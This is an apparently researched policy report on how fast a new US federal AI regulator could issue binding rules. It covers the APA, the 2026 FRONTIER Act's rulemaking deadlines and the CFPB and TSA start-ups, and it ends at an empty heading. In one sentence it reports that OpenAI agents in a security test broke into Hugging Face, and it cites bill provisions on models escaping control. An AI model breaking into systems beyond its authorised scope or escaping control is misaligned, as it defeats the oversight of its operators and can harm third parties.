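# How quickly a new federal AI regulator could issue binding rules

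## What makes a federal rule binding

The United States has no federal regulator for the most capable AI models. Several bills that would create one were before Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law. Passing one would not settle what AI developers have to do, because Congress usually writes duties in general terms and leaves an agency to fill in the details. The agency must then follow a public procedure, set mostly by the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), before its requirements bind anyone. The time between the president's signature and the first binding requirement can therefore be long and depends a good deal on which legal instrument the agency uses.

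### Where an agency's power comes from

A federal agency gets its authority over private companies from laws passed by Congress. Presidents can sometimes also delegate powers that the presidency already holds, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). Congress may grant general authority over an activity when it creates an agency, or it may direct an agency to solve a particular problem. The agency must cite its legal authority in both the proposed and the final published rule, and a court can strike down a rule that exceeds that authority.

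When a federal agency stays within the authority Congress gave it and follows the required procedure, the rules it issues have the force of law. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 1987 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington that the agency "stands in the place of Congress and makes law". Lawyers call these regulations legislative rules, and "binding rules" is a plainer name for them. The government can penalise violations.

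Congress gives agencies the power to issue binding rules mainly because their technical staff can work out details that legislators cannot. Critics object that the officials who write the rules answer to voters only indirectly and may drift from what Congress wanted. Congress can meet that objection by writing more precise statutes, which leave the agency less to decide. Precise statutes can also save time, because an agency may in some cases skip the public-comment stage when Congress has already dictated a specific outcome that comments could not change.

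The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, cannot make binding rules. Its staff can evaluate a model and advise the developer, but they cannot require the developer by regulation to follow the advice.

### Statutes, rules, orders, guidance and agreements

Federal action on AI in 2026 has come in several legal forms, and only some of them bind companies.

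A statute can impose a self-executing duty, one that binds without any agency rule. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, the nearest federal example is still a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on July 23, 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors want requirements that vary with the developer's size, including model cards (documents that describe a model and its limits), independent audits and incident reports. If Congress enacted duties like these with a start date and enough detail to follow, developers would have to meet them from that date even if no agency had issued a rule.

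Agencies issue legislative rules. On November 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, released one on AI chips. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop buyers from getting round the limits on chip shipments by using the chips remotely through data centres in third countries. It restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The bureau released it as an interim final rule, which takes effect without a prior proposal and is open to public comment afterwards. Despite the name, such rules carry the full force of law, according to an older legal overview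 from the Congressional Research Service.

American law schools have long taught that the APA divides agency action into rulemaking, which produces rules, and adjudication, which produces orders. *Embedded Rules*, an article on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s website, starts from this division. An order settles the position of a particular party. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on two models from one developer, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic said it would disable both for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported on June 13 in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. By July 1 Commerce had given permission for their return, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The number of companies affected is only a rough test of what counts as an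 order, because the APA's definition of a rule includes statements of "general or particular applicability", so an agency can in principle write a rule for one firm.

Agencies use guidance to explain how they read the law or plan to use their discretion. Guidance needs no public comment and can take effect on publication, but it may not create new duties. For example, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 30 days to release directives and guidance that would, among other things, help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. A hospital that ignored the guidance would break no law. The order also called for "Binding Operational Directives", which bind only federal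 agencies. If an agency puts a new obligation in a document it calls guidance, a court can treat the document as a legislative rule that skipped the required steps and set it aside.

Voluntary agreements come last. On May 5, 2026, CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. No statute required the three companies to sign. Under the agreements, government evaluators test models before release, often in versions with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that more than 40 evaluations had been completed by that date.

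A voluntary arrangement can seem compulsory in practice. In the June executive order, the president called for a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Officials had 60 days to design it and had finished by August 3, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The text was still not public in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. A developer that had watched Anthropic withdraw two products in June might well agree. But the president expressly ruled out reading that part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing, so the government cannot use it to punish a developer for staying out. Because the framework is not binding, officials could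 produce it in two months, and a later president can drop it without any public procedure.

### From proposal to final rule

Unless Congress has prescribed a different procedure, agencies ordinarily follow section 553 of the APA to create, amend or repeal a legislative rule (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). For example, an AI regulator that set a computing-power threshold in a rule would normally have to repeat the procedure to change it.

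The agency begins by publishing a notice of proposed rulemaking, or proposed rule, in the Federal Register. If the draft is significant, the White House reviews it first. The notice must state when and how the public can take part, the legal authority for the rule, and either its terms or a description of the subjects and issues. Agencies usually also print the full text with a preamble on their data and reasoning. Under Section 553, an agency need not publish the notice if it names everyone subject to the rule and they are either served personally or otherwise have actual notice. This looks feasible with only a handful of frontier developers, but it would save little time because the agency would still have to take comments.

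The agency then opens a comment period, in which anyone interested may submit written data, views or arguments. The APA sets no minimum length for this period. Agencies generally allow 30 to 60 days, and sometimes 180 or more for complex rules. A court reviewing the rule considers the length as one factor in deciding whether the public had an adequate opportunity to comment. The agency must justify its choice from the whole record of comments, data and expert opinion, and may not adopt a rule on the grounds that more people wrote in favour than against.

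Then the agency publishes the final rule, together with what section 553 calls a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Despite the word "concise," the agency has to answer the significant comments, though not every comment, and explain why it rejected the alternatives. It may also change the text in response. A change that is a logical outgrowth of the proposal can go straight into the final rule, but a major change may require a supplemental proposal and another round of comments. AI rules seem vulnerable to this delay, because a model with a new ability could appear while the agency is still reading comments, and a requirement that nobody could have anticipated from the proposal would be hard to add at the end.

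Section 553 does not apply to military and foreign affairs functions or to government grants, benefits and contracts, and an agency with good cause may skip prior notice and comment. Congress can also lengthen the process. If a statute calls for rules "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing", the agency must hold something close to a trial, with evidence and, where needed for a full account of the facts, cross-examination. Other statutes add public hearings or oral testimony to the ordinary steps. The wording of an AI bill can therefore change the timetable considerably.

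### The 30-day and 60-day waits

Under section 553, an agency must publish a finished rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, so that the people it covers have time to prepare. The agency can shorten or drop the wait for good cause, and rules that lift a restriction are exempt.

The Congressional Review Act adds a longer wait for major rules, broadly those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. Before any rule takes effect, the agency must send a report on it to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. A major rule must then wait until at least 60 days after it is published or Congress receives the report, whichever is later. This period overlaps with the ordinary 30-day wait, so a major rule waits 60 days, not 90. The statute applies the 60-day wait only to major rules, although the Office of the Federal Register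 applies it to all "significant" rules, a wider group. The president can lift the longer wait by executive order in an emergency or where national security requires it, and an administration might readily invoke national security for AI rules.

Suppose an AI regulator publishes a final rule on March 1, 2028. If the rule is not major, it can take effect on March 31. If it is major and Congress receives the report the same day, the earliest effective date is April 30. If Congress receives the report on March 10, the earliest date is May 9.

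### Four dates that people confuse

A final rule is published on the day it appears in the Federal Register. News reports tend to say that an agency has "issued" a rule on that day, or earlier, when the agency posts the text on its website. The effective date is when the rule takes legal effect. A compliance date is the deadline for companies to meet a particular provision, and one rule can have several. Enforcement begins later, when the agency first acts against someone for a violation.

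In the same invented example, the agency might publish a major rule on safety audits on March 1, 2028. The rule might take effect on April 30 but give developers until January 1, 2029 to file their first audit. If a developer missed that deadline, the agency might investigate and impose a penalty in the autumn of 2029. Any of these four dates could reasonably count as when the rule arrived, and the first and last are more than a year and a half apart.

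An estimate of how quickly a regulator could issue binding rules should measure the time from when the statute becomes law to the effective date of the first legislative rule. The publication date is too early an endpoint because a court can postpone a published rule's effective date while a lawsuit proceeds. The compliance date better reflects when developers have to change their conduct, but it depends on how much preparation the agency thinks a duty needs, and it can differ between paragraphs of the same rule. Estimates should still report compliance dates, because a rule could take effect within months but require little of anyone until compliance dates two years later. Provisions that require companies to report information to the government may also take effect later than the rest of a rule, since they may have to wait for separate White House approval under the Paperwork Reduction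 Act.

The first enforcement date also matters because a new agency needs investigators and lawyers before it can credibly threaten penalties, and it may not have them when its first rule takes effect.

### The route in order

From statute to enforcement, the ordinary route has these stages:

1. Congress passes a statute that gives an agency power to make rules.
2. The agency acquires a head, staff and money.
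3. The agency drafts a proposed rule, sends it for White House review if it is significant, and publishes it.
4. The public comments, and the agency revises the text and writes its reasons.
5. The White House reviews the final text if it is significant, and the agency publishes it and reports to Congress.
6. The 30-day or 60-day wait runs out and the rule takes effect.
7. Compliance dates arrive, and the agency can begin to enforce.

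Lawsuits, a vote of disapproval in Congress or a change of president can stop or reverse a rule after publication. Congress can speed up the process by setting the agency a deadline, or make a rule unnecessary by writing the requirement into the statute itself. The agency can save time by issuing an interim final rule and taking comments afterwards or, if its statute allows, by sending an order to a single company.

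## What the 2026 AI bills would ask of a new regulator

For now, the federal government deals with frontier AI developers mainly through the June 2026 executive order and the voluntary framework officials built under it. A regulator with rulemaking power has only been proposed in bills, and the most developed bill would give it 180 days to write three sets of rules.

### What the June order set up

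The executive order gave existing agencies tasks with short deadlines and created no new agency. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), one group had until August 1 to set up a classified process for measuring what advanced AI can do in cyber operations. The group consists of the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, NIST, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The group's benchmark determines which systems count as a "covered frontier model".

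The Treasury is fairly new to AI, but it co-leads work on both the benchmark and the voluntary framework for sharing models before release, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* It has published little about which of its offices will do the work.

A classified test suits a voluntary scheme better than a binding one, because a company that faced penalties would need to know in advance whether its model fell under the rules. With a threshold based on computing power, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, a developer can check its own training records to see whether its model is covered.

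Conner's charge that the framework amounts to de facto licensing depends on what happens to a developer that stays out. Nobody can refuse a developer permission under the order, as a licensing authority could. But the government has other powers that could make it hard to stay out, and it used one within two weeks of the order, when it put export controls on two Anthropic models. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*, the administration appears to prefer governing AI through cybersecurity, national security, infrastructure and procurement to building a regulatory regime. If that is right, the pressure on developers comes mostly from outside the order, and the promise that the framework is voluntary gives them little protection against it.

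### Where the bills stand

Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act comes closest to creating a general regulator for frontier developers. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) released in early June. That draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

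On July 23 the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft, which covers frontier oversight, as a separate bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, said the original draft was 269 pages long and that seven weeks from draft to introduction was fast for Congress on any subject.

Progress then slowed. In August one of the co-sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pressed for a committee vote in September. He also wanted to add language on keeping models contained, after OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On September 16 Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan call for House leaders to act immediately (Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).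 As of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service, which republishes congressional press releases. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it and take it back through committee. The summary came out only six weeks before that date, so Trahan is probably drafting for the next Congress. The terms may well change, but the July text remains the most detailed guide to what Congress might ask of a regulator.

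### The three rules due in 180 days

Section 3 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to make every regulation under section 553 of the APA. The Under Secretary would therefore normally use notice and comment but could still use the exceptions in section 553.

The Under Secretary must have "issued" or "prescribed" three sets of regulations by 180 days after enactment, so publishing a proposal by then would not be enough. The bill sets no special effective date for them, so the ordinary waiting periods would apply. Rules issued on the last day would take effect on about day 210, or day 240 if they were major.

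The duties depend on a developer's size. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" one also had gross revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates. The thresholds for a "very large" one are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

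#### Minimum requirements for safety frameworks

Large developers would have to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

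The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for these frameworks, and the regulation has to address at least nine topics:

- how the developer draws on widely accepted standards and practices;
- the thresholds it uses to decide that a capability could be catastrophic;
- how it tests models against those thresholds;
- how the results affect decisions to release a model or use it internally;
- the use of outside assessors;
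- when and how it updates the framework;
- security for unpublished model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- the response to critical safety incidents;
- internal governance.

The bill lets the office cover each topic with either a sentence or a technical standard, so much of the drafting time depends on how ambitious the Under Secretary is. The Under Secretary must then review the regulation at least once a year.

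#### Licences for independent verifiers

Very large developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside body with a federal licence to judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. This is the longest of the three assignments. The regulation must cover conflicts of interest and funding, and it must set out what goes into an application. An applicant has to submit a plan that describes:

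- its benchmarks and methods;
- its procedure for prescribing corrective action and checking that the developer carries it out;
- how its methods will keep pace with changes in the technology;
- any subcontractors;
- the qualifications of its staff.

The rule must also state the findings that justify a licence and six grounds on which the Under Secretary must revoke one, including that new technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete. The bill also calls for procedures to form expert panels, minimum requirements for the assessments, provisions on corrective action, and a secure way to submit reports that contain trade secrets.

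The hardest part is probably the standard verifiers would apply. They would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. There is no agreed method for weighing the benefits of a general-purpose model against a small chance of mass death. The Under Secretary would have to tell verifiers how to do it, or at least what counts as a competent attempt, and then defend that choice against comments from developers and safety groups. Before licensing a verifier, the Under Secretary would also have to find every element of its plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the standard.

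#### Criteria for modifications

The remaining regulation is much shorter. It must define a "substantial" change to a model, which requires the developer to publish a new transparency report, and a "material" change to a framework, which requires the developer to publish a justification within 30 days.

Short rules can still be contentious. Developers update their models constantly, and the definition of a substantial modification determines how often they have to report. The bill gives only a little guidance. It defines the term as a significant change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so the regulation would have to explain when one is required.

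This provision also contains a faulty cross-reference. It refers the Under Secretary to "subsection (t) of section 2", but section 2 numbers its definitions and has no subsection (t). The intended definition can still be identified, because t is the twentieth letter of the alphabet and the twentieth definition is the right one. Sponsors usually fix such errors in committee. If they left these in, the office would have to cite a faulty provision as its authority.

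Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill describes all this as "narrow" rulemaking authority. That description fits the subject matter, since the Under Secretary could not regulate AI in general, but it is less informative about the workload.

### Other work on the same clock

The 180-day deadline also covers two confidential reporting channels. Developers and members of the public would use one to report critical safety incidents, such as stolen weights or loss of control over a model. Large developers would use the other to submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Setting up secure channels takes engineering as well as legal work, and the same small staff would presumably have to manage it while writing the rules.

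The main duties of large developers begin after one year. They must publish and follow a framework, retain an independent auditor, and file a disclosure statement with a fee. The statute sets these dates, and they apply even if the Under Secretary finishes the rules late. The requirement to hire a licensed verifier, however, starts one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that has room for a client, so a late licensing rule postpones it by the length of the delay.

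If the president signed the July text unchanged on March 1, 2027, the three rules and both reporting channels would be due on August 28, 2027. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks by March 1, 2028. If the first suitable verifier then got its licence on June 1, 2028, the biggest developers would have until June 1, 2029 to retain one.

The Under Secretary may also write rules on report formats, redactions and how state attorneys general opt in to receiving reports. These rules are optional and have no deadline. Only an attorney general who has opted in can sue for penalties under the reporting provisions, and the bill lets them opt in "pursuant to" the Under Secretary's regulations. If the office never wrote the opt-in rule, it could arguably keep the states out of enforcement altogether.

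The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation but not lower them. A company that built a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations would stay outside the act until Congress amended it. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The Secretary of Commerce can issue emergency orders against a particular model, and must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit some of the informal pressure that led to the complaint about de facto licensing. Export controls imposed on other grounds would seem to be unaffected.

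Delay would matter more because the bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier-safety laws as the target. The July text sets no delayed start or end date for this ban, so it would apply from enactment, while the federal duty to publish a framework would begin a year later. If courts read the ban as covering the existing state laws, developers could have fewer obligations during that year than before.

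### The office behind the deadline

The July bill provides for the Under Secretary who must do all this in a definition, paragraph 21 of section 2, which names the post and leaves the appointment to the Secretary of Commerce. Nothing else in the text sets up an office. The bill authorises no money and gives no special hiring power. The Under Secretary can charge large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of the registration system, so the fee could not pay for the people who write the rules.

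The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was far more generous. It gave most of the same responsibilities to CAISI, which already tests models, under a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft lists the center in the opening subtitle, with the definitions. The draft authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, let the center pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, and allowed it to collect a wider range of fees. The July bill does not mention CAISI.

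Critics of the FRONTIER Act object to this change because a new office would have to find a leader and then recruit staff before it could begin consulting on rules due within six months. They argue that this would leave an unprepared regulator with very large responsibilities. The criticism seems right about the bill's text, but it is weaker as a prediction, because sponsors often add funding and organisational provisions later, and a bill that began as part of a larger package may have lost them in the split.

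The $100 million was an authorisation, which permits Congress to spend money but does not provide it. Appropriators would have had to supply the funds in a separate act under either version, so the June draft was certain to provide only CAISI's existing staff and the power to hire quickly.

The July arrangement has one advantage for speed, because the Secretary of Commerce could fill this under secretary post alone, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. Trahan's November revision reportedly gives up that advantage by placing the work in an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. That would be a stronger basis for an agency, but it would mean waiting for the Senate.

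### Rival proposals

Other bills differ over who should be in charge, and some would create no rule-writing regulator. In June, the House Science Committee approved a bill by Obernolte that would write the existing standards center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's amended text (2026) would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation and give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to establish it within NIST. The committee's short description, *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*, refers to identifying risks and coordinating government and industry, and mentions no duties for developers.

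The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is much stricter. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and bar them from releasing a model if they did not comply.

| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Main instruments | First deadline after enactment |
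|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; the Secretary for emergency orders | Notice-and-comment rules, licences for verifiers, emergency orders, civil penalties | 180 days for three sets of rules and two reporting channels |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Center for AI Security and Innovation, within NIST | Risk identification and coordination with industry | 60 days to establish the center |
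| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 text | Department of Energy | Compulsory evaluation, a ban on release without compliance, daily fines | 90 days to establish the programme |

The two shorter deadlines are for setting up a body or a programme. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline is the longest in the table, but it is the most demanding because it is the only one that requires finished regulations.

Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill would establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. It defines a frontier model by its capabilities, not by a count of computing operations (U.S. Senate, 2026). The definition covers any model, or combination of models, that performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the national economy, or public health or safety. It also covers models that someone could modify to reach that level.

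This definition would stay useful longer than a computing threshold, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less training. It would also cover a dangerous model from a small company. But someone has to decide which models meet it, and a company that disagreed would have grounds to dispute the decision before any duty applied to it. A regulator working from Warner's definition might therefore need a rule or a formal determination to establish whom it regulates. The FRONTIER Act avoids this step by putting a number in the statute.

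## Setting up the agency

The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline would start when the president signed the bill, before the new office had a head, staff or money. To publish a proposal, the office would need an official with the legal power to sign it, lawyers to draft it, economists to estimate its costs and engineers who understand the models. Among past agencies, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued its first rule six weeks after Congress created it, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took 18 months to issue a rule that imposed new duties on companies.

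### A head who can sign

Under the Constitution, the president nominates the government's senior officers and the Senate confirms them, but Congress can let a department head appoint lesser officers without Senate confirmation. If someone who does not lawfully hold the office signs a rule, a company can ask a court to throw the rule out.

Senate confirmation can easily take 180 days. The White House has to choose and vet a candidate, who must then file financial disclosures before a committee holds a hearing. The final vote has been quicker since autumn 2025, when Senate Republicans changed the chamber's practice so it could confirm lower-ranking nominees in large groups. That October the Senate confirmed more than 100 people in one vote. An assistant secretary for AI could be confirmed in such a group, but the steps before the vote would still take months.

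Acting officials usually cover a vacancy. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 generally lets them serve for 210 days, and longer while a nomination is pending. But the act applies when the previous holder has died, resigned or become unable to serve, so it arguably does not cover a post nobody has held. Congress can avoid the problem by naming an interim official in the statute that creates the agency, or by giving the rulemaking power to a sitting secretary who can delegate it.

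The November revision of the FRONTIER Act reportedly requires the agency's head to be confirmed by the Senate. If Congress passed the act with that requirement and named no interim official, senators who opposed the law could delay all of the agency's rules by delaying the nominee's confirmation. Something close to this happened at the CFPB.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the CFPB, on July 21, 2010. The bureau would take over consumer-protection powers from seven federal agencies and gain some new ones. Most of these powers would start on a single date, which the Treasury could set from six to 18 months after the signing, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2010 the Treasury chose July 21, 2011 (Treasury Department 2010). The organisers therefore had a year from the signing to hire people before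 the bureau had to regulate anyone.

The money came much sooner. Most agencies depend on annual spending bills, but Dodd-Frank let the CFPB draw on the Federal Reserve, up to a yearly maximum. The organisers asked for $18.4 million on August 11, 2010, and received it the next day, three weeks after the law was signed. CFPB's *CFO update for the second quarter of fiscal year 2012* (2012) lists transfers totalling about $150 million by the day the bureau opened. Republicans, many of whom opposed the bureau, took control of the House in January 2011, but they could not use an annual spending bill to cut off its funds.

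The bureau could therefore hire quickly. The staff numbers in this table and the funding figures from 2011 on come from the CFPB's *Financial Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2014).

| Fiscal year (ending September 30) | Staff at year end | Requested from the Federal Reserve | Legal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 58 | $18 million | – |
| 2011 | 663 | $162 million | $498 million |
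| 2012 | 970 | $343 million | $548 million |
| 2013 | 1,335 | $518 million | $598 million |
| 2014 | 1,443 | $534 million | $608 million |

The bureau never reached its funding limit in these years, so a lack of money does not seem to have slowed its growth. It also took on about 232 employees by transfer from other federal agencies in fiscal 2011, HousingWire reported, equal to roughly a third of its staff at the end of that year.

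Only a small share of the CFPB's early staff could have worked on rules. The bureau had 757 employees at the end of 2011, and just over half of them worked in supervision and enforcement (CFPB 2012). The division that handled research, markets and regulations had 10%, or about 76 people, and the general counsel's office had about 35.

Some specialist work had no one assigned to it for months. Dodd-Frank required the bureau to analyse how each proposed rule would affect the cost of credit for small businesses. In January 2011, the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Board reported that the organisers had not yet identified anyone to do this (Thorson and Coleman, 2011). This did no immediate harm because the organisers did not plan to propose any rules before July, but a regulator with a 180-day deadline would not have that much time.

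#### Seventeen months without a director

On July 18, 2011, three days before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened, Obama nominated Richard Cordray as its director. In May, 44 Republican senators had announced that they would block any nominee until Congress changed the bureau's structure, and 41 votes were enough to block one.

Dodd-Frank named an interim official, but with limited powers. Thorson and Coleman concluded that until the Senate confirmed a director, the Treasury Secretary could use the powers that came from older agencies, including the power to write rules under existing laws, but not most of the new powers the act created. For example, he could not ban unfair or abusive practices under the act or supervise non-bank firms such as payday lenders.

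On January 4, 2012, Obama appointed Cordray without a Senate vote, using the president's power to fill posts while the Senate is in recess. This let the bureau use its new powers. The Senate confirmed Cordray on July 16, 2013, two years after his nomination and almost three years after the law passed.

In 2014 the Supreme Court held that other appointments Obama had made on the same day as Cordray's recess appointment were invalid. In its *Ratification of Bureau Actions* (2020), the CFPB accepted that Cordray's appointment was not constitutionally proper either. But Cordray had already published a notice, a month after his confirmation, affirming "any and all actions" he had taken as a recess appointee, as quoted in *State National Bank of Big Spring v. Geithner*. A federal appeals court upheld the notice in 2016. If the Senate had kept refusing to confirm anyone, there might have been no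 lawful director to sign it, and the rules that relied on the new powers would have been easy to attack.

#### The bureau's first rules

Existing rules stayed in force when the powers moved to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), so companies had rules to follow from the first day. The bureau published a list of the rules it would enforce on July 21, 2011. That December it republished the regulations under 14 laws in its own name, as interim final rules. These added no new substantive duties, according to the CFPB's *Finalization of Interim Final Rules* (2016), and the bureau did not make them final until April 2016. It had no director in December 2011, but it didn't need one to republish these rules because they came under older laws.

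New rules took longer. Congress had told the Federal Reserve to start writing rules on money transfers abroad and the CFPB to finish them within 18 months. The bureau issued the final text on January 20, 2012, a day before the deadline, and later amended it. The rule took effect in October 2013.

The bureau also needed a rule defining which larger non-bank firms it would supervise. The rule relied on one of the new powers, so the bureau could not have issued it without a director. It came out on July 20, 2012, six and a half months after Cordray's appointment and again a day before the deadline. It took effect at the end of September, 26 months after Obama signed the law.

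The CFPB's best-known early rule required lenders to check that borrowers could repay their mortgages. The Federal Reserve Board proposed it in May 2011, as Mondaq notes, while the CFPB was still hiring. About 18,000 comment letters arrived, and the bureau took over the task of answering them in July. It gathered more mortgage data, reopened the comment period and issued the final rule on January 10, 2013, 11 days before the deadline. The rule took effect on January 10, 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Ability-to-Repay Rule*.

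Although another agency had already drafted and proposed the rule, finishing it took 20 months, and it did not take effect until three and a half years after the law passed. One year of that was a deliberate delay to give lenders time to change their systems, and AI developers would no doubt ask for something similar.

*The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (Fischer and Rodriguez 2013), a review for the Bipartisan Policy Center, praised the bureau's record on deadlines and pointed out that the Securities and Exchange Commission had missed about half of its own under the same act. The commission had decades of experience and needed no start-up period, but it relied on annual appropriations and had a great many rules to write. The review also found that the compulsory rules had taken up much of the bureau's time and left its oversight of non-bank firms limited.

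### The Transportation Security Administration

Congress created the TSA on November 19, 2001, ten weeks after the September 11 attacks. The statute placed it in the Department of Transportation, and its first head took office on January 7, 2002, seven weeks later.

On December 31, 2001, before he arrived, the department published the first rule, an interim final rule that charged airline passengers a security fee. Congress had exempted the fee from section 553 and wanted collection to begin within about 60 days. Passengers started paying on February 1. A second interim final rule, from the TSA (2002), imposed a fee on airlines from February 18. The fees helped pay for the agency. Both rules were easy to write quickly because the statute had settled the main policy question, leaving mostly amounts and paperwork.

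The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already had aviation security rules. On February 17, 2002, 90 days after the law was enacted, the TSA took over the FAA's security work, along with the related staff, property, records and unspent money. TSA's *Assumption of Civil Aviation Security Functions and Responsibilities* (2002) kept existing FAA rules and orders in force until someone changed them. Five days later, FAA and TSA's *Civil Aviation Security Rules* (2002) moved the regulations to the new agency and tightened them to match the statute. The agencies issued it as a final rule and took comments afterwards, until March 25, although the GAO, Congress's audit office, classed it as a major rule.

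Companies did not always have to comply soon after a rule was published. On the same day, the TSA published a rule that required security programmes for operators of aircraft weighing 12,500 pounds or more. In August 2002 it was still taking comments on what such a programme should contain, and it set a compliance date of December 1. According to the *Part 1540 Regulatory History*, it then moved the date to February 1, 2003, and later to April 1. Operators therefore had more than a year after publication before they had to comply. An AI office could easily repeat this if it rushed out a rule requiring developers to follow a safety standard it had not yet written.

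The statute also required federal employees to take over passenger screening within a year. The TSA met the deadline by hiring tens of thousands of people. But screening was a government service, so most of the work needed recruiters and trainers more than rule-writers.

Congress gave the TSA lasting authority to issue regulations and security directives without notice, comment or the cost-benefit analysis that the White House normally requires. The agency can use this authority when its head decides that a measure must come out immediately to protect transportation security. A board of senior officials from several departments reviews the measure, which lapses after 90 days unless the board ratifies it. This goes further than the ordinary good-cause exception, because Congress specified in the statute when the agency can skip the usual steps.

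The TSA is not especially quick when it uses the normal procedure. It proposed security requirements for air cargo in November 2004 and finished them in May 2006, as the *Part 1542 Regulatory History* records. In August 2007 Congress ordered a rule on security training for railway, transit and bus workers, with deadlines of about a year or less, but the TSA did not publish a proposal until December 2016 or the final rule until March 2020. By then the agency had a head, thousands of experienced staff and a secure budget, so start-up problems cannot explain the delay. More likely, the urgency of 2001 had faded and other work came first.

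### What a frontier AI office would have

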